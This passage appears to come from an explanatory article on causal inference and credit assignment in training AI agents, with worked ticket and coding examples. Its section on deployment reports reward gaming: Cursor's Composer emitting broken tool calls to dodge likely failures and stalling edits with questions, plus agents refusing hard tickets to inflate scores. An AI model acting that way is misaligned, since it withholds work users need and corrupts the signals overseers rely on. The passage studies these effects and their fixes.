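for every value of Z, and averages h over all tickets to get E[Y | do(a)]. If both proxies are right 80% of the time, the solution for escalation is h = 1.067 when W indicates an easy ticket and 0.233 when it indicates a hard one. (These are not probabilities, so a value above 1 is allowed.) Half of the tickets have each label, and the average is 0.65. The same steps give 0.55 for answering. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports clinical tests in which earlier observations served as Z and current ones as W. The method ranked policies correctly in 82–100% of cases where naive estimators failed.

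| Method | What it rests on |
| :--- | :--- |
| Weighting or doubly robust estimation | The propensities or predictions account for every confounder |
| Instrument | It influences the outcome only through the action |
| Two proxies | They are related to each other only through the confounder |
| Sensitivity bounds | The confounder changes the odds of the action by no more than Γ |

Liao and colleagues combine instruments and proxies from several datasets when no single dataset has all the variables the calculation needs. Their method also allows for differences between the places that supplied the data and the place where the policy will operate. For simple linear models, the guaranteed upper limit on its error halves when the amount of data quadruples, if the assumed causal diagram is correct.

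### Recent methods for hidden confounding in offline learning

Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use neither instruments nor proxies and set no Γ. Their method, Causal-DQN, assumes the worst about every case in which the demonstrator did something else. For a single decision, the value of an action is at least

P(a | s) × E[Y | a, s] + (1 − P(a | s)) × (lowest possible reward)

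and the learner picks the action with the highest such bound. In their version of the video game Pong, a skilled demonstrator sees the whole screen, but the learner can't see the opponent. The demonstrator hits the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner, so central shots look better than they are. A standard learner trained on this play scored −20.8, about the worst possible, and Causal-DQN scored 21.0. Over 12 games with parts of the screen hidden, it averaged 1.04 on a scale where the demonstrator scores 1 and random play scores 0. The standard learner averaged 0.10.

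Confounding may not explain all of this gap. Standard learners also tend to overrate actions that are rare in the records, and the bound corrects that too. It also favours actions the demonstrator chose often, which is a good policy when the demonstrator is an expert, and the main comparison includes no learner that simply copies the demonstrator. In the ticket example with difficulty left out, the bounds are 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225 for escalating and 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 for answering, so the method would choose answering. Answering succeeds 55% of the time, which is above its bound, so the guarantee holds even though answering is the worse action.

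Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, give confounded records a more modest role. They calculate an optimistic estimate φ of how good each situation is, and then let the agent learn from its own trials with the reward

y + γφ(next situation) − φ(current situation)

where y is the ordinary reward and γ is the discount on later rewards. The added terms encourage the agent to explore promising situations but don't change which policy is best, however wrong φ is. The records can therefore slow learning down, but they can't redefine success.

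The test used 18 versions of six simulated robot tasks, each with some sensor readings hidden from the learner. The new method averaged 1.29, where 1 is the result for the same learner without the extra terms. Shaping with a conservative estimate that ignored confounding averaged 0.85. Much of the new method's gain came from a single task with an unusually variable result, so its median of 1.09 is a better summary. A learner with memory averaged 1.93 because it did extremely well on a few tasks, but its median was 0.89. The new method didn't help when the one-legged robot couldn't sense any of its joint angles.

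In their survey of causal reinforcement learning, da Costa Cunha and colleagues test a simpler use of a proxy, giving it to the learner as an extra input. This learner earned 65% more reward than one without the proxy, and the average error in estimating a policy's value fell from 0.39 to 0.20. As in the survey's other experiments, part of the gain in reward probably comes from the learner having more information when it acts, not from removing confounding.

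### Imitating an expert who knew more

A developer may skip estimation and train the agent to imitate experts. This can fail if the experts knew something that the agent doesn't. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates the problem with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the box with the prize. A model trained on many such demonstrations correctly learns that the chosen box always contains the prize. If the model then has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random and predicts a prize with certainty. It treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, as if an expert had made it. The correct prediction is a 50% chance of a prize, because a random choice gives no information about the boxes.

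In a longer example, the best of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If an imitator plays machine 3 and treats this as the expert's choice, the odds that machine 3 is the best rise sixfold. A loss alone should cut the odds to a third, but together the two updates double them, so the imitator becomes more confident in machine 3 after losing on it. Imitators that reasoned this way settled on a wrong machine in two of three short runs. Those that treated their own actions as interventions, and learned only from the payouts, found the best machine in all three.

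A support agent that imitates better-informed staff could make the same mistake. It might escalate a ticket more or less at random, then read its own escalation in the history and tell the customer that the fault is serious. The agent should remember the escalation because it affects what happens next, but shouldn't treat it as evidence of what an expert would have known. Language models face this problem whenever they continue their own text. Ortega and colleagues expect little harm when the rest of the conversation already reveals what the expert knew.

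One remedy is to let the agent act during training and have an expert who knows the hidden facts show what they would have done at each point. The agent's own actions then carry no information about those facts, and it learns not to infer anything about them from what it did. The expert has to be available during training, because recorded demonstrations alone aren't enough in general. Once the agent departs from a recording, the recording no longer shows what the expert would have done next.

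Later work uses the term "imitation gap" for the loss from copying a better-informed expert. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) points out that such experts never demonstrate how to find out what they already know, so a fruit-picking robot that copies people may not learn to explore. When the expert acts on facts the imitator can't see, even a perfect imitator can only copy the expert's average behaviour across those facts, so a support agent that can't judge difficulty would escalate tickets at random.

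The problem has returned in self-distillation, where a language model (the student) learns to imitate a copy of itself that has seen the solution (the teacher). *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gave a small model the beginnings of failed attempts in both roles. The teacher recovered a correct answer in 77% of cases and the student in 37%. Much of what the teacher does therefore depends on information that the student won't have. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) finds that better-informed teachers express less doubt, and a student that copies their confidence may stop checking its work. The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) concludes that hints are riskier the more they presuppose the solution. *Better than Your Teacher* (2024) reduces the harm for language-model agents by keeping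 the informed teacher's actions close to those an uninformed teacher might take.

### What models can learn about causes from passive data

Despite these failures, a model can learn by imitation how to discover causes, as Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) show in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They trained an agent to imitate an expert in small systems of five variables. The expert first changed each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to maximize a target variable. Variable D never influenced variable E in the training examples, but in the test it was the main way to influence E, and the agent had to discover this through its own experiments. The agent earned close to the maximum reward, and its choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched simple rules or correlations.

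This is compatible with the result of Ortega and colleagues. The expert in these experiments had no hidden knowledge, because it learned how each system worked through trials that were part of the record. The imitator could run the same trials and get the same information. Its training data also went beyond passive observation, because it described interventions and their results, even though the imitator only read about them.

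Explanations also helped. In another task, the rewarded object always differed from the rest in colour, shape and texture, all three at once, so agents couldn't tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations mentioning shape later chose by shape when the three features no longer varied together. A language model with 70 billion parameters, given four worked examples of experiments on two features, could experiment successfully on a third, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

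The systems were small and had no feedback loops. Lampinen and colleagues still expect agents that also train on their own actions to do better. The support agent could use records of staff who escalated some tickets by coin flip, compared the results and changed their practice. It could learn from them how to run such a trial for a new product. Records of staff who escalated only the tickets they thought were hard contain no trial to imitate.

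## Dividing credit among the steps of a long task

Take a coding agent that has to fix a bug. It searches for the file that contains the bug and picks the right one half the time. It may then write a summary of the file before it edits anything. It writes one in 90% of the runs where it has the right file and in 10% of the others, because a relevant file gives it more to summarise. The fix works 80% of the time with the right file and 20% of the time with a wrong one, whether or not there is a summary. In 1,000 runs:

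| | Summary | No summary |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Right file | 360 of 450 succeeded (80%) | 40 of 50 succeeded (80%) |
| Wrong file | 10 of 50 succeeded (20%) | 90 of 450 succeeded (20%) |
| All runs | 370 of 500 succeeded (74%) | 130 of 500 succeeded (26%) |

The summary doesn't affect the result, but runs with a summary succeed 48 percentage points more often than runs without one. The confounder is the file, which depends on the agent's earlier step. Long tasks have many such confounders because early steps affect both the later steps and the result.

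### Noise from one method, bias from another

The policy gradient handles this case correctly on average, as long as the policy's input includes the file. In runs with the right file, the update for writing a summary is 360/0.9 − 40/0.1 = 0. In the other runs it is 10/0.1 − 90/0.9 = 0.

In any one batch, though, the update is rarely zero. Suppose the developer trains on 128 runs at a time and subtracts the average success rate of 0.5. In the 64 or so runs with the right file, the estimated effect of a summary has a standard error of about 21 percentage points. The agent will therefore write more summaries after some batches and fewer after others, purely by chance. Over 100 batches the error falls to about two points, but a long task may contain dozens of steps like this one. Zhang describes a study in which agents rewarded only at the end of a run settled into repeating the same actions,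 which the study attributed to noisy credit.

A developer could reduce the noise by scoring each step separately. The crudest score is the success rate of the runs that contain the step, which is 0.74 with a summary and 0.26 without. After 1,000 runs, the standard error of the difference is under three percentage points, but the estimate converges to 48 points even though the summary's true effect is zero. An agent rewarded with this score will write a summary every time and still fix half the bugs.

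Zhang's survey, which covers 69 papers up to the end of July 2026, defines the credit for a step a as

credit = E[R(run with a) − R(run with a′) | same state before the step]

where R is the final reward and a′ is an alternative action drawn from a stated distribution. Everything after the step has to follow the same rules in both runs, including the agent's later policy and the test of success. The choice of alternative matters a lot. Opening the right file is worth 60 points compared with opening a wrong one and 30 compared with the agent's usual search. Compared with asking a colleague who always knows the file, it is worth nothing.

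The survey sorts the evidence for such credit into four tiers:

| Tier | What produces the credit |
| :--- | :--- |
| Restored intervention | Running both actions from the same restored state |
| Observational comparison | Comparing past runs that reached the same state, if nothing else influenced the choice |
| Model-relative counterfactual | Asking a model what would have happened otherwise |
| Prediction or proxy | Scoring the step by something that goes with success |

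### Replaying from a saved state

The developer can save the coding agent's state just after the search, make the agent write a summary in one branch and skip the summary in another, and let both branches run to the end. When the developer repeats this many times from a state with the right file, both branches succeed 80% of the time, so the summary's credit is zero. Zhang proves that the average difference between the branches is unbiased if the replay restores everything that affects the outcome and both branches follow the same rules afterwards. Using the same random numbers in both branches can reduce the noise without changing what the comparison estimates.

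The drawback is that measuring the summary's effect in that one state with a standard error of five points takes 128 runs per branch, or 256 in all. Repeating this for each step of a 50-step task would take 12,800 runs. VinePPO, a 2025 method that Zhang reviews, uses far fewer continuations from each point in a mathematical solution and takes their average success as the baseline for judging the model's next step. It beat ordinary PPO on two sets of mathematics problems.

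This method suits mathematics because a solution is only text, and the model can continue from any prefix. But feeding the text back in may not recreate the model's exact internal state, so Zhang recommends running some identical branches to see how much they differ. For an agent that uses tools, the developer also has to restore the files, databases and web sessions. If the first branch edited the file and the second starts from the edited version, the summary will get credit for the edit's effect.

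### Comparing actions taken from matching states

Different runs of one task often pass through the same state without any replay. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, use these coincidences. Their method, GiGPO, gives each run the usual group-relative advantage and adds a second one for each step. To calculate it, the program collects all the visits to a state across the group of runs and compares what followed:

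step advantage = (discounted return from this step − mean for the state) / scale

The scale is either the standard deviation or 1. Finding the matches needs only a lookup table, which adds less than 0.002% to training time.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent shops on a simulated website. In the first run it clicks the second item on a results page, sees that it is wrong, goes back, clicks the first item and buys it. In the second run it clicks "next page" and never finds the item. If rewards lose 5% of their value per step and the scale is 1, the returns are 0.95 for clicking the right item, 0.86 for the wrong item and 0 for the next page. The corresponding advantages are +0.35, +0.25 and −0.60. The order is sensible, but the wrong click gets positive credit because the agent recovered from it. With only three clicks to compare, luck determines most of these values.

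The example also shows that states that look the same on screen can have different histories. On the second visit to the results page, the agent's history already shows that one item is wrong. In *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, He, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared GiGPO's advantages with those from groups whose remembered histories also matched, and found clear differences. Advantages based on whole runs were even further from the matched-history values. But steps that matched in both state and history were rare and their groups were small, so using them alone would make the estimates very noisy.

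To fix this, they compute an advantage at each level of matching and average the results, giving more weight to longer shared histories. If the agent remembers two earlier steps, the weights in one setting are 1/6 for matching only the current screen, 1/3 for also matching the previous step, and 1/2 for matching both earlier steps.

He and colleagues call the mismatch a bias, but it mostly biases the credit rather than the training update. Suppose the coding agent's screen looks the same whichever file it found, and the program groups runs by screen. Summaries then get an average advantage of 0.74 − 0.50 = +0.24. But the average advantage is +0.30 in runs with the right file and −0.30 in the others, with or without a summary. If the policy's training input includes the file, these amounts cancel in the average update, as any other baseline would, though they still add noise. Repeated visits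 to a screen within a run can make the cancellation slightly inexact, because the first action may affect what else is in the group. The bias matters if the developer leaves the file out of the training input or reads the +0.24 as the effect of summaries.

A state that occurs only once gives no comparison. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a state whose visits all had the same return gives none either. Feng and colleagues rely on agents revisiting pages and rooms because of mistakes and loops, so a better agent may produce fewer matches. *TRCA* (2026) finds more matches by comparing only selected fields, such as the page type, the inventory and the state of the search query, but each field left out is a possible confounder. For the coding agent, matching on whether a file is open would produce far more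 matches than matching on the file's name, but it would credit the summary.

### Process reward models trained on outcomes

A process reward model is a learned predictor that scores each step of an attempt. People can label the steps, but many developers derive the labels from outcomes. Math-Shepherd, as Zhang describes it, samples several continuations from each step of a mathematical solution and labels the step correct if enough of them reach the right answer. AgentPRM avoids these extra runs, which take a lot of resources when an agent uses real tools. It learns a value V(s), the predicted chance of success from state s, by adjusting each prediction toward the next one. Its developers report that this needs an eighth of the samples.

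AgentPRM then combines the changes in prediction by a standard formula:

δ_t = r_t + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

advantage of step t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

where r_t is any reward at step t, γ discounts later rewards, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. If λ is 0, a step gets credit only for the immediate change in the prediction. If λ and γ are both 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving the final reward minus V(s_t). The predictor is then just a baseline.

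Suppose the predictor's input includes which file the coding agent found. Finding the right file raises the predicted chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8, and writing the summary leaves it at 0.8. Every step then gets the correct credit with little noise.

Now suppose the predictor is given only a hint about the file, such as its name, which points to the right answer 80% of the time. After a good hint it predicts 0.68. If a summary follows, the prediction rises to 0.78, and if none follows it falls to 0.38. Both predictions are accurate, because a summary is evidence that the agent has the right file. But with λ at 0, writing a summary earns 40 points more than not writing one. Setting λ to 1 removes this bias but brings back the noise of the original method. Values in between leave some bias and some noise.

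A step predictor needs the same inputs as a predictor of whole outcomes, including everything that affects both the agent's choices and its success. Sampling more continuations doesn't make up for a missing input, because even if Math-Shepherd's labels are right for each state, the model trained on them may still rely on whatever tends to accompany a good state.

Adding up step scores also lets an agent collect extra reward by inserting safe, high-scoring steps. PURE (2025) instead values a state by the lowest score among the remaining steps, so extra steps can't make up for a bad one. Zhang reports that this makes the scores harder to exploit. Using the lowest score would not correct a summary's score that was already too high.

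### Hindsight credit

Once a run has succeeded, one can ask whether knowing this makes each action look more likely. Hindsight credit assignment, a method from 2019, uses the ratio

ρ = P(a | s, success) / π(a | s) = P(success | s, a) / P(success | s)

where π is the agent's policy. Success conditioning multiplies an action's probability by the same ratio. If s includes the file, summaries make up 90% of the actions in successful runs with the right file and 90% of all actions there, so ρ = 1 and the summary gets no special credit. If s leaves out the file, ρ = 0.74/0.50 = 1.48. The ratio has a causal meaning only under the same condition as a matched comparison.

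*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models with a method called HCAPO. The method adds the successful outcome to the agent's prompt and measures the probability the model then assigns to each action the agent took. It only scores actions already in the run, although Zhang's survey describes it as generating alternative continuations. The scoring takes about 8% of training time, because scoring text is much faster than generating it.

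HCAPO divides an action's hindsight score by the average hindsight score of all the steps in the run and limits the result to between 0.8 and 1.2. This compares the action with the other steps instead of with its own probability without hindsight, so predictable steps score well even if knowing that the run succeeded doesn't change their probability.

In the coding example, the true ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for finding the right file and 0.9/0.9 = 1 for the summary that follows. HCAPO would instead divide the hindsight probabilities, 0.8 and 0.9, by their average of 0.85, which gives 0.94 for finding the file and 1.06 for the summary. This calculation treats each step as a single token and ignores a setting that flattens the scores. With that setting, the scores are 0.99 and 1.01, so the useless summary still scores slightly higher.

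HCAPO also departs from the theory in a way that exaggerates differences between actions. The original method averages ρ times the return over all runs from a state, including those where the agent did something else. HCAPO applies ρ only to the run that contains the action, which counts the action's success rate twice. With exact probabilities and no limits, the right file would get 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 on average and a wrong one 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, a gap of 1.20, which is twice the true effect.

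The reported results are still good. The table shows success rates for a 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld (a set of simulated household tasks) and WebShop (the shopping site in the earlier example).

| Training method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| GRPO, whole runs only | 77.6% ± 5.2 | 66.1% ± 3.7 |
| GiGPO | 90.8% ± 1.3 | 72.8% ± 3.2 |
| HCAPO | 91.4% ± 2.3 | 73.8% ± 2.8 |

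Tan and colleagues used the same settings as the GiGPO paper but copied the figures for the other methods from earlier papers. The differences between HCAPO and GiGPO are smaller than the variation between three training runs. HCAPO's agents took about 5.8 steps per shopping task, compared with 7.8 under GRPO, which suggests the scores discourage some wasted steps. But shorter runs already earn more under HCAPO because it discounts the final reward, and the paper doesn't separate the two effects.

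The method gave too little credit to necessary early steps. When the task was to clean an object, the model rated the cleaning as useful but sometimes gave low scores to walking to the right place or opening a cupboard. Averaging each step's credit with the next step's raised the larger model's ALFWorld score from 91.4% to 96.9%, but a smaller model's score barely improved.

A model's judgement of why a run succeeded is itself a prediction. If the model learned from programmers' writing that careful people summarise a file before editing it, it may assign a higher probability to the summary when told the run succeeded, whether or not summaries help this agent. Replaying runs with a sample of the highest-scored steps removed would show whether the scores reflect the steps' effect on success.

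### Corrections that the model proposes itself

In *InT*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026) ask a model to find and correct its own mistakes. They give the model one of its failed solutions to a mathematics problem, along with a correct reference solution. The model identifies the first wrong step and writes a replacement. The researchers then test the replacement by replay, letting the model continue from it without the reference solution and counting how often it succeeds.

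On 334 problems that the model had failed in all 128 earlier attempts, they tried 32 continuations of each kind:

| The model continues from | Problems solved at least once |
| :--- | :--- |
| The original wrong step | 29 |
| The point just before it | 31 |
| A correction written without the reference solution | 47 |
| A correction written with the reference solution | 80 |

The paper also reports that corrections raised the average success rate 22-fold, from 0.07% to 1.56%. The 0.07% is hard to reconcile with the table, which shows 29 of 334 problems solved in 32 tries each. Even with only one success per solved problem, the average would be 0.27%, so the increase may be closer to sixfold.

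The first two rows matter most for credit assignment. Removing the wrong step and letting the model try again hardly helps, because the model usually goes wrong anyway. The "first error" therefore caused almost none of the failures, compared with what the model would otherwise have written. The correction has a large effect, and we can call that effect causal because the text before the correction is the same in every case. But some of the effect may come from information in the reference solution. Yang and colleagues discarded corrections that contained the final answer, but the remaining ones could still hint at the method.

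For training, they kept 1,076 corrections that led to at least one success in 32 tries. This filter lets some useless corrections through. If a problem has a 1% chance of success per try without a correction, one that does nothing passes 28% of the time. They trained the model to imitate the text up to and including the correction, then applied ordinary reinforcement learning. Also training on the rest of the successful solution nearly halved the number of problems solved, perhaps because it left the model less to explore.

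On a test of olympiad-level problems, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 25.6%. Reinforcement learning alone reached 23.5%, so the corrections added about two points. Over all four test sets the average was 34.9% with corrections and 32.0% without. (The paper's own averages include performance on the training problems, where the gain was much larger.)

Tasks for agents with tools rarely come with a reference solution, and developers can't always restart an agent from the middle of a task. The method could work well for agents when a reference solution exists and the task can be restarted midway, as with a software bug that somebody has since fixed.

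### Credit among several agents

Suppose three agents share the coding task. One searches for the file, another writes the summary and the third makes the fix. If all three get the team's result as their reward, the summariser, like the summary step, gets no incentive on average and a lot of noise. Ranking agents by the team's success rate when they take part would be worse. If a coordinator calls in an expert only for hard support tickets, the team could again succeed on 45% of tickets with the expert and 75% without.

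A difference reward addresses this by comparing the team's result with what it would have been if one agent had done something standard:

D_i = R(everyone's actions) − R(the same, with agent i's action replaced by a default)

Agent i's action does not affect the second term, so any change to that action that raises D_i raises the team's reward by the same amount. The second term acts as a baseline that removes some of the noise from the other agents. If the default is to write nothing, the summariser's difference reward averages zero.

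These rewards need not add up to the team's result. If two reviewers would each have caught a bug, removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero. If a task needs both of its agents, each gets full credit. This is acceptable for training, because each agent still learns what its action changes, but it is misleading for deciding which agents to keep. A manager who saw the two zeros could dismiss both reviewers.

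The Shapley value instead credits each agent with its average improvement to the outcome when the agents are added one at a time, taken over every possible order. The shares always add up to the total, and in both of these examples each agent gets one half. But an exact calculation needs the result for every subset of agents, which means 1,024 subsets for a team of ten. SHARP (2026) samples some of them, and Zhang cites average improvements of 14.1% over the other multi-agent methods SHARP was tested against.

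All these calculations depend on how the rest of the team responds when one agent changes. For example, if the summariser is absent, the fixer may read the file more carefully. Rerunning the team includes that response, but deleting the summary from the record and holding the other messages fixed does not. C3 (2026) avoids rerunning the team by having a language model estimate how the run would have gone without a given turn or agent. Zhang classes the result as model-relative because it depends on the model's assumptions about the team unless someone checks it against real reruns.

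### Locating the agent and step that caused a failure

Developers also ask language models to read the record of a failed run and say which agent and step caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this, Who&When, built from the failures of 127 multi-agent systems. The paper's best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

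Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several in October 2026. On records averaging nine steps, GPT-5.6 Terra found the right step 52.4% of the time. On records averaging 29 steps, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82.1% of cases but the right step in only 35.7%. The older Opus 4.8 found the right step in 39.3% of these records. Every score on the longer records is a multiple of 1/28, so the two models' step scores probably differ by a single record.

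The same study found that small models' internal activations contain more information about the faulty step than their answers do. With a seven-billion-parameter model, a simple classifier trained on the activations identified the faulty step in the short records with 47.6% accuracy, compared with at most 14.3% for prompting. The comparison favours the classifier because it learned from labelled failures and the prompts used none. The classifier may also have learned where annotators tend to place the blame.

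In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) say the labels are meant to identify the decisive error, which is the earliest error whose correction would have turned failure into success, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones free to adjust. Their method looks at how each agent used what it received from the others. In one run, a program correctly found that the two US presidential birthplaces furthest apart were Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy. Tracing the wrong answer backwards leads through both steps, although only the second introduced an error.

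Across 1,228 failed runs, BLADE matched or beat seven other methods at finding the step:

| Type of failure | Right agent | Right step |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Natural, hand-crafted systems | 58.6% | 31.0% |
| Natural, automatically generated systems | 66.7% | 54.0% |
| Injected, Magentic-One | 84.0% | 80.9% |
| Injected, DyLAN | 59.2% | 56.6% |
| Injected, MetaGPT | 65.4% | 65.4% |

The first and third rows both come from Magentic-One, a general-purpose team of agents, yet step-level accuracy is 31% for natural failures and 81% for errors that researchers inserted. Run length explains part of the gap, since accuracy on the injected failures drops to 56.1% in runs with more than seven agent steps. An inserted error may also stand out from the text around it. Guo and colleagues found clues in the log that revealed the altered step in 636 of 811 injected runs, and they removed those clues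 before testing. Results on natural failures are therefore a better guide to how well a method will work in practice.

The labels are uncertain too. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that one failure often has several valid explanations, and finds that models do well when the scoring allows for this. The replays in *InT* also suggest that labels are uncertain, since a step can be plainly wrong without changing the result. Unless someone reran the task with the step corrected, the label is a reader's opinion about the cause.

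Punishing an agent for every step that such a method blames would often mean punishing it for the wrong one. Random mistakes would only slow learning, but a method that tends to blame whichever agent spoke last would teach that agent to stay quiet. It is safer to use the method to choose a few suspect steps and then test them. *DoVer* (2025) edits the suspect message, reruns the task from that point and checks whether the result improves. This confirmed or refuted most of the explanations it tried. DoVer needs detailed logs and a way to restart the system midway. It also edits only the messages of the agent that directs the others, so it can't repair a failure caused by a missing tool.

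## Checking the credit given to agents in deployment

Companies now train agents on what happens when people use them. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this with its coding model Composer. Cursor deploys the model in its product, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model, and tests the new version before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data come from the current version of the model. Cursor had already used the method on Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and learns from whether users accept or reject its suggestions. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, according to Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain.

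Customer-service companies do something similar. The website for Fin, Intercom's support agent, announced a plan to train models on "every successful resolution", which sounds like success conditioning. Intercom's *Announcing Fin Apex* (2026) introduced a model trained on the company's own service data and reported that one large customer's resolution rate rose overnight from 68% to 75%. VentureBeat adds that the reinforcement learning relied on real resolution outcomes.

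Sellers also charge by outcome. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* lists a price of $0.99 per resolved conversation. Salesforce introduced payment per resolution in July 2026, and in November Zendesk announced plans in which customers set an "Outcome Budget". The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reports that OpenAI offers some major customers a similar option.

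These companies define a resolution differently. Fin's includes a customer who reads an answer and leaves without asking for more help, and Sher confirms that this covers customers who leave frustrated. Salesforce promises no charge if the customer "walks away unhappy". Zendesk waits 72 hours and then has a language model read the conversation and judge whether the agent solved the problem. That is stricter than counting silence as success, but it makes the outcome a prediction, with the weaknesses of any learned reward. Under Zendesk's older rules, a customer on Zendesk's support forum checked 100 tickets and found that the agent had not in fact resolved about 30 of them. (This is one customer's complaint, so it says little about the usual error rate.)

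The price can also give the seller a bad incentive. Suppose the seller earns $0.99 for each ticket that the support agent from the earlier examples resolves itself, and nothing for tickets it escalates. The seller now earns $371 per 1,000 tickets. Answering every ticket would raise this to $545 but resolve 550 tickets, whereas escalating every ticket would resolve 650 and earn nothing. Fin reduces this problem by charging for handoffs that the buyer has set up in advance.

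### Unequal tasks

Suppose a company compares two support agents by the share of tickets they resolve. Agent B is better at both easy and hard tickets, but the company sends it most of the hard ones.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Easy tickets resolved | 85% | 90% |
| Hard tickets resolved | 35% | 40% |
| Easy tickets as a share of those received | 80% | 20% |
| Overall score | 75% | 50% |
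| Score on an equal mix | 60% | 65% |

A's easier mix gives it a lead of 30 points (60% of 50), and B's greater skill reduces that by five, to the 25 in the table. A sensible manager who sends hard tickets to the better agent will produce this result, even though neither agent has done anything wrong. If the company then replaces B with A, it will resolve 45% of B's tickets instead of 50%.

Comparisons over time have the same weakness. With these agents, a 14-point rise in the share of easy tickets would raise the resolution rate by seven points, as much as Intercom's customer gained with the new model. An overnight jump of that size probably came mostly from the model, but randomly splitting conversations between the old and new models would have given better evidence.

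### Refusing hard tasks

If B may refuse tickets, it can raise its score from 50% to 90% by refusing all the hard ones. Out of every 1,000 tickets sent to it, B will then accept 200 and resolve 180, instead of resolving 500. Even if A takes the other 800, it will resolve only 280 of them, so the company will resolve 40 fewer tickets overall.

An agent can learn to avoid hard tasks even without an explicit option to refuse them. Cursor's model Composer reads files and runs programs by issuing commands called tool calls. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which the tool call was invalid. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to emit broken tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those attempts never received a negative reward. Suppose success earns a reward of +1 and failure −1. A genuine attempt with a 30% chance of success then earns −0.4 on average, so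 training makes such attempts less likely. Attempts with broken calls are discarded rather than penalized, so they become more common. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a question, since it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Training on its own trials did not prevent this, because asking the question did cause a higher reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed with real users, who want their work done. That is true only where the reward reflects users' disappointment, which it didn't in either case.

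Tab is harder to judge. ZenML, summarising Cursor's account, reports a 21% reduction in suggestions shown and a 28% increase in the accept rate. If both are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). Showing fewer unwanted suggestions is an improvement, since they interrupt people. But the accept rate would also rise if Tab stopped attempting difficult edits, so a developer should also check the number accepted.

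The simplest fix is to count every task the agent was offered, but B's refusals then lower its score to 18%. This is too harsh on an agent that is right to refuse, so it's better to score a refused ticket by its outcome after someone else takes it. If A took over, B would score 46% by refusing hard tickets and 50% by accepting them, a difference that matches the harm to customers.

### Surgeons' report cards

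Surgeons faced similar incentives in the early 1990s. New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for heart bypass patients in December 1990, and added figures for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania published both from November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) studied the effects of publication using 1987 to 1994 records from Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans. It compared changes in these two states with changes elsewhere, and measured how ill patients were by their hospital costs in the year before treatment.

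Between 1990 and 1994, those earlier costs fell by 7% among bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania and stayed flat in the other states. Among heart attack patients, they rose by about 9% in both groups of states. Surgeons had therefore shifted towards healthier patients, with severity falling by about 4–5% in the main estimates. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

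Among patients who had the operation, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point. Surgeons choose whom to operate on, so that fall alone doesn't show that the policy worked. Dranove and colleagues therefore also followed everyone admitted with a heart attack, an emergency in which hospitals have little choice of patient. In this group, bypass operations became more common, but only among the healthier patients. Patients who had been in hospital the year before were readmitted with heart failure about two percentage points more often, on a base of 9.4%. Average mortality didn't fall, and may have risen slightly.

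Dranove and colleagues conclude that the report cards did harm in the short run. They also found a benefit, since more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, and they allow that quality might improve in the longer run. The evidence comes from two states and at most four years, and another change in those states at the same time could have affected the results. According to the blog Healthcare Economist (2012), later work by Chen and Meinecke found both patient selection and better quality when report cards are public. The blog notes that patients and surgeons choose each other at the same time, which makes the two kinds of selection hard to separate.

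### Executives and luck

Boards often pay chief executives for results that nobody in the company caused. In *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001) estimated how much of each company's performance could be predicted from events outside the executive's control, including changes in oil prices, exchange rates and industry-wide performance. They then estimated how pay responded to the predicted part. One of their samples covered 51 large American oil companies from 1977 to 1994. Pay rose about as much for a lucky gain as for any other gain. Companies with stronger oversight paid less for luck, and each additional large shareholder on the board reduced this pay by 23–33%.

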